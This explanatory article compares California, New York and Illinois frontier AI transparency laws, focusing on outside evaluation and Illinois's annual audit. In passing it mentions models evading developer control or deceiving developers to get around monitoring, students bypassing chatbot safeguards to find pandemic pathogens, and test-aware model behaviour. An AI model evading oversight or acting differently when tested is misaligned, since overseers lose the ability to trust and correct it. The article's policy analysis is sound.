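# Third-party assessment requirements in frontier AI transparency laws

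## The laws, their terms, and how outside assessment entered them

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The first was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, and it was thoroughly rewritten in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). All three laws place their heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

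The laws differ on whether someone outside the company must check what it publishes. California and New York require developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators but do not require an audit. Illinois requires an independent audit every year from 2028.

### Who and what the laws cover

All three laws define a *frontier model* as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained such a model or has started to. The rewritten New York law counts operations from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that shape a model's behavior. A model can therefore exceed the threshold through later training even if its original run did not, as the law firm Cooley pointed out in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a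 California Makeover* (2026).

Computation is an imperfect guide to danger, as the experts who advised California acknowledged. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quoted their view that a compute threshold works best as an easy first screen for companies that may deserve a closer look. The laws add a second screen based on revenue. They define a *large frontier developer* as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The committee had proposed $100 million, which it thought was high enough to spare start-ups.

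The harm in view also has a definition. In the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate published it, *catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

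- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already publicly available in much the same form, as well as a fall in the value of a company's shares. Cooley traces New York's definition to California's law, and Illinois bases its risk assessments on the same term.

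A large frontier developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a *transparency report*, often as a system card, the technical document AI companies already issue with new models. It must also notify the state of certain serious events, which the statutes call *critical safety incidents*.

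### Evaluation, audit and verification

*Third-party assessment* refers to checks by people outside the developer. Different kinds of checks establish quite different things, but the debate over these laws has not always distinguished them. When California's expert group took public comments in March 2025, for example, some respondents used "audit" for what others called an evaluation.

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do. The Assembly committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students explored whether chatbots could help people without specialized training create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had got around the safeguards and identified four candidate pathogens. The exercise showed what the chatbots could do, but it did not establish whether the companies behind them had followed their own safety policies.

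An *audit* checks whether a company complies with a law or with its own published framework. If a framework commits a developer to test each new model for knowledge of biological weapons before release, an auditor would ask for the test records and compare their dates with the release dates, and might never use the model itself.

In *government verification*, the state does the checking. The version of the RAISE Act that lawmakers first passed, print B of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), let the attorney general read a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions federal law required. An official could then compare the public version with the fuller one. A government can also delegate this work to an *independent verification organization*, an outside body it recognizes as qualified to assess AI systems.

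### Why disclosure seemed too little

Much of the argument for outside assessment in the California and New York debates goes back to the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, and convened a group of experts to advise on what should come next. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the group. Its report endorsed no particular bill. The group's approach became known as "trust but verify", meaning that developers report on their own risks and other people have some means of checking the reports.

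The report's best-known comparison is with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. The group argued that AI developers likewise know the most about what their models can do and how they might cause harm, and that policymakers and outside experts would make better decisions if they could see this information.

The tobacco example alone supports disclosure, because the companies had evidence that the public needed to see. To argue for outside assessment, the experts used the example of energy companies, whose simulations had predicted several future harms from their products. The group thought that independently validated evidence could have helped policymakers limit the damage, though this can't be tested directly.

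The group also argued more generally that disclosure can only pass on what the developer knows, and developers do not fully understand the risks of a technology this new and fast-moving. AI differs from tobacco in this respect, since even a perfectly candid AI company could publish a misleading picture. The experts saw three advantages in evaluators who are neither the developer nor its contractors. Thousands of people are willing to probe these models, far more than any company employs; they bring backgrounds and disciplines that developers lack, which helps expose blind spots; and they have no commercial tie to the company whose model they are testing. The experts also argued that having outsiders verify safety claims gives companies an incentive to be careful, because careless companies stand out and careful ones may reduce their exposure to lawsuits.

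The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades his own exam. It also observed that the reports companies already publish with their models vary so much in detail that some models can look safer than others without good reason.

Legislators in three states drew on this case when they wrote compliance audits into their bills, but the report's reasoning supports open evaluation more directly. Scale and diversity are advantages of having many people evaluate models. A single auditor reading one company's records provides neither, though it may provide independence.

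### The audit clause in California

Seven texts matter to the history of the clause, and only some of them ever became law.

| Text | Status | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Bill; the governor vetoed it | Yes |
| RAISE Act as introduced, March 2025 | Superseded draft | Yes, every year, with no long delay |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 and signed in December 2025 | Enacted, then replaced | No |
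| SB 53, Assembly committee version, July 2025 | Superseded draft | Yes, every year from 2030 |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | Law, in force since January 2026 | No |
| RAISE Act as amended, 27 March 2026 | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Yes, every year from 2028 |

SB 1047 would have required developers to retain an outside auditor to assess their compliance with the bill, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set auditing standards. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut a model down.

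Newsom objected that the bill targeted the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical study of where the technology was heading. He raises no objection to auditing in the parts of his veto message that the committee reprints, so the audit clause seems to have failed because he vetoed the bill for other reasons.

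Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, followed it with a narrower bill, SB 53. In July 2025 he expanded SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and public computing, to cover safety disclosures and incident reports, but at that stage it did not require audits. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the experts' "trust, but verify" approach.

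The Assembly committee supplied one a week later. Its amendments, to which Wiener agreed, would have required a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too vague for compliance to be judged. The second question looks like an attempt to stop companies from protecting themselves with loose wording. The auditor would have needed staff or contractors with expertise in corporate compliance and the technical safety of AI models, and access to any materials reasonably required for the audit. The developer would have kept the full report, and the attorney general would have received a high-level summary.

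The committee explained that the date reflected concerns about the immaturity of outside evaluation. People who commented on the experts' draft had said that the field lacked agreed standards and that evaluators had trouble getting access to the models. The committee thought these problems justified delaying the requirement but not dropping it. In its view, government can help create a market that serves the public when ordinary economic forces do not, and four years' notice of a legal requirement would give auditing firms time to form.

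The committee's second reason rested on the mistaken claim that New York had passed an audit requirement. New York's legislature had removed the requirement before passing its bill, and the committee's footnote links to an earlier print. The committee called the requirement arguably the most significant difference between the two states' bills, and said that New York's passage of it showed how important auditing might be.

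California dropped its clause before the end of the summer. San Francisco Public Press reported that late amendments eliminated the audits, cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections and relaxed reporting duties, and that Wiener had softened the bill after technology lobbyists complained of too many constraints. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that the bill was weakened after industry lobbying.

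There is good evidence that the industry pressed for a lighter bill and got one. It is an inference from the timing that lobbyists singled out the audit clause, or that it was removed because of them. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress formally opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce, with a coalition of trade groups, opposed it unless amended. But they took those positions when the text had no audit requirement, so the positions don't show why the clause was removed. The auditing industry's immaturity is a documented reason for the 2030 start date. It may also have counted against the clause in the final weeks, though the four-year delay already partly addressed that concern.

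### The audit clause in New York

New York's proposal included a third-party audit from the beginning. When Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act, he circulated a memo listing four things AI companies should do, the second of which was to have a third party review their safety plans. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) traces each of the four through to the final law.

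The first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dated 27 March 2025, contained the original clause, which was more demanding than California's would be. Audits would have begun when the act took effect, or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer if that came later. The auditor would have seen unredacted materials and produced a signed report on the company's compliance, any failures, and its internal controls, including whether the executives responsible for compliance had real authority. The company would have had to publish that report with appropriate redactions. Another provision made the audit practicable by requiring a company to write its safety protocol in enough detail for an outsider to tell readily whether the company was following it.

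The bill that passed in June 2025 no longer contained either provision, in the New York State Senate's print or in the New York State Assembly's matching *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* remarked on the awkward timing, since California's experts had published their support for third-party assessment that same week.

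It is unclear why the audit clause was removed. The same amendments removed protections for whistleblowers because Bores's office believed that New York's labor law already covered most of the conduct in question, but MultiState reports no corresponding reason for removing the audit. Industry opposition is a possible reason, though most of the documented opposition came in the second half of 2025, after the clause had been removed. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 against AI regulation in the state.

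That later fight was over whether New York should have its own law. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul sent back the bill with its text crossed out and replaced by a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, according to people who described the document to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). She reportedly threatened a veto otherwise. The two sides settled through a "chapter amendment," a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill as it stands and legislative leaders agree to introduce a second bill that changes it. Hochul signed on 19 December. Her approval memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentions published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office, but not audits. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026.

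The act Hochul signed in December did not require an audit, although some widely available accounts say it did. The amending bill repeals the article "as proposed in" bills S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B, which identifies the version she signed, and that version has no audit clause. Davis Wright Tremaine lists an audit among the signed act's requirements. Cooley writes that the act required an annual audit and that the March amendment dropped it "entirely" to match California. Cooley also attributes to the act a whistleblower section and a definition of "large developer" that match the March 2025 draft, so the firm probably worked from the wrong version of the bill.

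Hochul's insistence on California's model explains well why the rewritten law has no audit requirement, but it cannot explain why the requirement was deleted months earlier, before California had a law to align with. The rewriting did remove a different safeguard, the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also added a duty, absent from the December text, for large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists this duty among the law's requirements.

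On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that directed federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws and warned against 50 discordant ones. Copying California's law also made the RAISE Act easier to defend against that criticism. Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted the harmonization in the act's favor and described both states' laws as "trust but verify." The California committee had used that phrase to argue that an independent auditor was necessary, but by then it had come to cover laws in which the developer writes the disclosures and no independent auditor has to check them.

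### The Illinois votes

Illinois moved much faster. LegiScan's legislative tracking record, *IL SB0315* (2026), shows that the bill sat idle from April 2025 until Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first of four floor amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate adopted all four on 21 May and passed the bill that day, 52 to 5. The House passed it on 27 May, 110 to 0. Republicans in both chambers signed on as sponsors. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the bill was signed in July and calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

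Illinois requires the first audits in 2028, which gives the auditing industry two years less than California's committee had thought prudent. The law also departs from the uniformity that New York's governor had insisted on, because a company that complies with the California and New York laws will still have an additional duty in Illinois. Legislators voted on the whole bill, which includes incident reporting and whistleblower protections, so the votes are weak evidence of enthusiasm for auditing in particular. No House member voted against the bill, however, so the audit clause was not an obstacle there.

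## What developers must disclose about risk assessments and outside evaluators

Apart from the audit, Illinois requires much the same documents from developers as California and New York do. Besides the framework and the transparency report, a large frontier developer must give the state regular summaries of the risks from using its own models in-house and prompt notice of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must provide only a basic transparency report and the incident notices. The three statutes have few differences, and long passages match almost word for word.

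### The frontier AI framework

The framework comes first because the later documents refer back to it. California's law requires a large frontier developer to write one, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover:

- the national and international standards and industry best practices that the company builds in
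- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies in response, which the statute calls mitigations
- how it reviews the risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- its use of third parties
- when it will revise the framework, and how much a model must change before a new transparency report is due
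- how it protects unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to run a copy of the model
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- the internal governance that makes sure staff carry all this out
- how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

The law lists the subjects a developer must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about each. For example, a developer must describe its thresholds, but it chooses them and need not express them as numbers. California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each subject. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the company "handles" them. The stronger wording may help New York's attorney general challenge a vague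 framework, but the statute doesn't define how much detail is enough, and it has not yet taken effect. Illinois legislators kept California's "approaches," even though they voted two months after New York's amendment became law.

The largest developers were already publishing documents like these voluntarily, as California's legislature acknowledged in its findings. They now have a legal duty to follow their statutory frameworks, whereas departing from a voluntary policy exposes them to criticism. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework for that law alongside its existing voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate documents may allow a company to make some promises that the state can't enforce directly, although the laws also forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them.

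A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can weaken a safeguard before explaining why. The developer also initially decides which changes are material. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes to safety frameworks.

In all three states, companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that reports by outside assessors also not be redacted merely to hide findings unfavorable to the developer. But the redaction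 clause does not require anyone to check deletions before publication, and the five-year rule mainly helps investigators who already have a reason to look.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version contains the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear in ordinary product documentation, and none of it describes how dangerous the model might be.

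A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and anything else it did to follow the framework for that model. It may put all of this in a system card. Because the duty is to summarize, the developer doesn't have to release its full test results or explain its methods well enough for another laboratory to repeat the work.

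The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to provide these summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims." This should make it easier to use software to compare many reports, but the format alone won't show whether a test result is right.

Published accounts differ on when the Illinois transparency reports begin. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm McDermott wrote before the governor signed the bill, gives the date as 1 January 2028. The enacted text applies that date to the framework and the audit. The transparency report clause has no delayed date, so it appears to take effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. For that first year, large developers in Illinois would have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois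 does not yet require, though they should already have one for California.

Whether a company must publish a transparency report depends on whether it deploys a model. The term *deploy* covers giving outsiders a model to use, alter, copy or build into other programs, but not access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore give an outside tester access to an unfinished model without having to publish a report at once. Without this exception, the law would discourage the testing that many of its supporters want. The definition also excludes models used only by the company's own staff, so these never require a transparency report.

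### Summaries of risk from internal use

A large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York and Illinois, the agency that receives the summaries must agree to the change.

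These summaries are confidential, and all three states exempt them from public-records requests. (New York's exemption cites the wrong section of the act for them, probably because of a drafting error.) New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's sharing clause mentions incident reports and reports from employees, but not internal-use summaries. The redaction clauses apply only to documents that a company publishes, but the company writes the summary, so it still has ample room to decide how much the state learns.

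The internal-use clause refers to "any assessment," which on its face requires a developer to pass on assessments it has made but does not require it to make one. The pressure to make assessments comes from the developer's framework, which must describe how the developer assesses internal risks and which the developer must follow. The clause also does not mention outside evaluators, so a state official could receive four summaries a year and never learn whether anyone outside the company had examined the models.

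*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check its account. But the paper considers the incentive to mislead weak, because published documents give regulators a record to use if a company's claims later prove incomplete or false. This argument is reasonable for a company that expects to be exposed, but less reassuring for models that only employees can see, since outsiders could rarely notice the discrepancy. The paper also suggests that companies could publish redacted versions of the quarterly summaries, which would give outsiders something to examine with little extra work for the companies.

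### Incident reports

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, whatever their revenue. The three laws use the same definition, which covers four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
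- a model deceives its developer to get around the company's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the name suggests. Stealing a frontier model's weights does not count if nobody is hurt, although the thief could use the copy long afterwards. Deception is the only item in the definition that requires no actual harm, and it does not count when it appears in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The evidence would usually come from a company's own monitoring, so the state depends heavily on the company to recognize an incident.

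California allows 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start when the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to postpone a report by prolonging an internal investigation. New York's text also lets the 72 hours start from a determination that an incident has occurred. It joins the two starting points with "or," which may lead to disputes over which one applies.

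If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws require notice within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. California's version dates from the July 2025 committee amendments in the State Assembly, which specified law enforcement. The enacted text also allows notice to other authorities.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
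|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail," how the developer "handles" each subject | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Start of the framework duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Receiving agency | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
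| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

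An incident report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it briefly. Members of the public may also file reports, but the agencies have to review only those from developers. The reports are exempt from public-records laws. The public instead gets an annual report with anonymized, combined information, starting in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. Because so few companies develop frontier models, the agencies may have to leave out much of the detail to keep the annual reports anonymous.

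### Why a developer can answer "none"

The three states' laws use the same wording in their two clauses on outside evaluators. The framework must cover "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of safeguards. A large developer's transparency report must summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved."

Neither clause requires a company to hire outside evaluators. Suppose a developer with $600 million in revenue tests a new model only with its own staff. It states in its framework that it relies on internal teams, and it writes "none" under outside evaluators in its transparency report. If both statements are true, the developer can comply with these clauses in California and New York, because it has described its approach and disclosed the extent of outside involvement.

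The two laws require a framework to describe "using third parties," but this is hard to read as a requirement to use them, because legislators in both states considered an explicit audit requirement and removed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* also interprets SB 53 as imposing no direct requirement for third-party evaluation. Even in Illinois, where the auditor will check compliance with the law, these clauses would allow a company to release a model that no outsider had tested.

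A company that reports using no outside evaluators still faces two constraints. The laws prohibit it from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. It must also follow its own framework. If the framework commits it to outside testing before every release, skipping a test is a violation, even though the law itself doesn't require the test. This makes a careful company's commitments binding, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend writing that the company "may" consult outside experts rather than that it "will."

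Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only when violations are fairly egregious. This concern is well founded for claims about test results, because an official can see from a website that a report is missing but not that a biological weapons test was badly designed. Disclosure could still help people compare companies. A customer or journalist who sees that one company's report lists "none" for outside evaluators while a competitor's names one can ask why, although the law does not require either company to answer.

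### The Claude Mythos 5.2 system card

Anthropic's latest system card shows how much a company may disclose when it uses an outside evaluator. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

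METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined Mythos 5.2 before release and contributed a summary to the card. The summary covered the model's capacity for AI research and development, meaning how much of the work of building better AI it could do. METR used the model through an API, which lets software send requests to a model and receive its replies. Anthropic also answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for an interview.

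METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. It based this conclusion mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's strong performance on one task, a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

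The terms of an evaluator's work matter almost as much as its findings. METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Disclosing these details about METR's independence goes beyond what the law requires, because a company could disclose "the extent" of an evaluator's involvement without mentioning payment, editing rights or the kind of access it gave.

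Less information is available about timing. METR dates its observations to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, which shows when it had reached its view but not how many days it spent testing. In another report, METR calls the version it examined "Model 3 Early," which suggests that Anthropic may have kept changing the model before release. None of the three statutes requires a transparency report to state how long an outside evaluation lasted or which version the evaluator examined.

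METR's agreement was also narrow in scope. It covered AI research and development, so it is no evidence about how the model would perform in planning a biological attack. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card, lists METR's contribution as section 2.3.6, with biological threats and cybersecurity in other sections. For its fuller view of AI research at Anthropic, METR refers readers to a separate assessment, which it finished later with much more internal information.

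Another omission concerns Anthropic's own tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined how the card deals with *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of transcripts from its automated behavioral audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this appeared to shape something it did, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema found no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate its safety, and readers cannot correct for that without such an estimate. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 43 percent figure, but a duty to summarize results does not clearly require developers to estimate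 how misleading those results might be.

A developer's outside evaluators can also change from one model version to the next. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 but did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had paused some external cybersecurity evaluations after an incident during testing, which might be connected, but the article leaves the reason open. The evaluator-disclosure clause requires a company to report only the "extent" of evaluators' involvement, so it need not explain why an earlier evaluator is no longer involved.

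### How the published frameworks measure up

One company's card can't show how well the industry is meeting these duties. Two broader assessments from 2026 come close to answering that question, though neither scores companies' documents against SB 53's list. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) grades the statute itself against a set of AI governance principles and finds only partial or vague alignment. It criticizes SB 53 for providing "disclosure of intentions" where the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. The criticism about verification is right, but "disclosure of intentions" understates the law, which also requires companies to carry out the intentions they publish.

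The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assessed companies against its own criteria and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws had some effect, though other pressures on the companies may also have contributed. The index also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. A framework with all of these weaknesses could still satisfy California's law, which requires a company to describe its thresholds, use of third parties and internal governance but sets no minimum standard for any of them.

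## The annual independent audit required by Illinois

From 2028, Section 10(d) of Illinois's SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it is complying with the law's central section, which includes following its own framework. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in Chicago on Monday, 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The Senate sponsor's press release, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, also puts the signing on Monday, but Latham & Watkins' alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July.

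### What the auditor checks

In the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section," meaning only Section 10, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The whistleblower protections are in Section 20, so an auditor could find a developer substantially compliant in a year when it punished a whistleblower. Some summaries make the audit sound broader. Latham & Watkins describes it as covering "the Act's requirements," and the Illinois Senate Democrats as covering "the law."

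| Duty | Section | Starts | Does the audit cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish, follow and update a framework | 10 | 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| Publish transparency reports | 10 | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | 10 | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 10 | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | 15 | 1 January 2027 | Only through the framework |
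| File a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee | 18 | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | 20 | 1 January 2027 | No |

Incident reporting is a partial exception. A framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow that description. If the developer commits in its framework to reporting incidents within the legal deadline, a late report departs from the framework and belongs in the audit. If the framework is less specific, the auditor may have no reason to check whether reports were on time.

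Section 17 of Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer satisfy the law by complying with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits of both catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting, which is more than SB 315 requires of its own audit.

A developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so breaking a promise in the framework also breaks Section 10. The auditor therefore checks both the company's own promises and the duties set by the legislature, such as publishing a transparency report by the time a model is released. The law firm Akerman mentions only the company's promises when it explains the audit, which leaves out much of what the auditor checks.

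The audit verifies that a developer kept to its framework and does not evaluate the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Section 10(d) does not require the auditor to test a model or decide whether it is safe. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the law as requiring "third-party audits of AI models," and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls them "safety audits." Both phrases are less accurate because they suggest that somebody will test the models. Akerman loosely compares the Act to federal securities law because it makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it.

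Suppose a company commits in its framework to release a model with advanced hacking skills only if its filters block at least 95 percent of a test set of harmful requests. The filters block 96 percent, a senior executive signs off, and the company releases the model. An auditor can confirm the score and the sign-off, and correctly report that the company complied. But if the test set was two years old and attackers had since found better ways to phrase their requests, the model could still be dangerous.

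Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill and acknowledges this limit. He told Dougherty that a company could take every step in its framework and the model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world." He would like the next law to provide for more outside evaluation of the models' risks and readiness for release.

Section 10 brings the auditor closer to questions of safety in two places. One is the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but its unredacted test results indicate that it can, an auditor who sees both should report a violation. The other is where a framework promises an outcome, such as not releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Such a promise is hard to check without forming some view of the risk. A cautious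 auditor might check only that the company's staff judged the risk and recorded their reasons, and the Act does not require more.

### Who can be the auditor

Only large frontier developers need an auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. No clause requires the firm to assign those experts to a particular audit, so an accounting firm that had hired AI safety specialists for other work could argue that it qualifies. The version of California's SB 53 that required audits specified expertise in corporate compliance as well as technical safety. Illinois specifies only technical expertise, though competence "to perform the audit" presumably includes knowing how to conduct one.

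A developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. An auditing firm that owned shares in a developer could not audit it, and a developer could not hire an evaluation start-up in which it had invested. The developer may pay for the audit, but whether and how much it pays may not depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest," so it is unclear whether a lucrative consulting contract with the developer would disqualify a firm. The Act relies on disclosure in the report for other conflicts, such as an auditor's employee who used to work for the developer. The developer chooses its auditor and does not need a state agency's approval.

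Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." The wording resembles that of financial auditing, where professional bodies publish detailed rules on gathering evidence and reporting conclusions. Some of those rules would apply easily to AI companies. An auditor can check that a document is genuine, or that an executive approved a release before it happened, much as they would at a bank. But financial auditing standards don't define adequate evidence that a company properly tested its model for biological weapons risks, and frontier AI has no settled standards for this either.

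### What the developer must open to the auditor

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The auditor can therefore compare the public framework with the full one and check whether each deletion protects a trade secret, security or another interest the law allows. This partly provides the outside check that the redaction rules lack.

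The access clause mentions materials but not staff, so an auditor has no express right to interview the researchers who tested a model or the executives who approved its release. Yet the auditor must assess in its report whether the developer has given senior personnel real authority over compliance, which would be difficult to judge from an organization chart. Auditors in other fields routinely question employees, so an auditor could argue that accepted auditing standards require interviews, or could insist on them in its contract. A developer could respond that the Act grants access only to materials.

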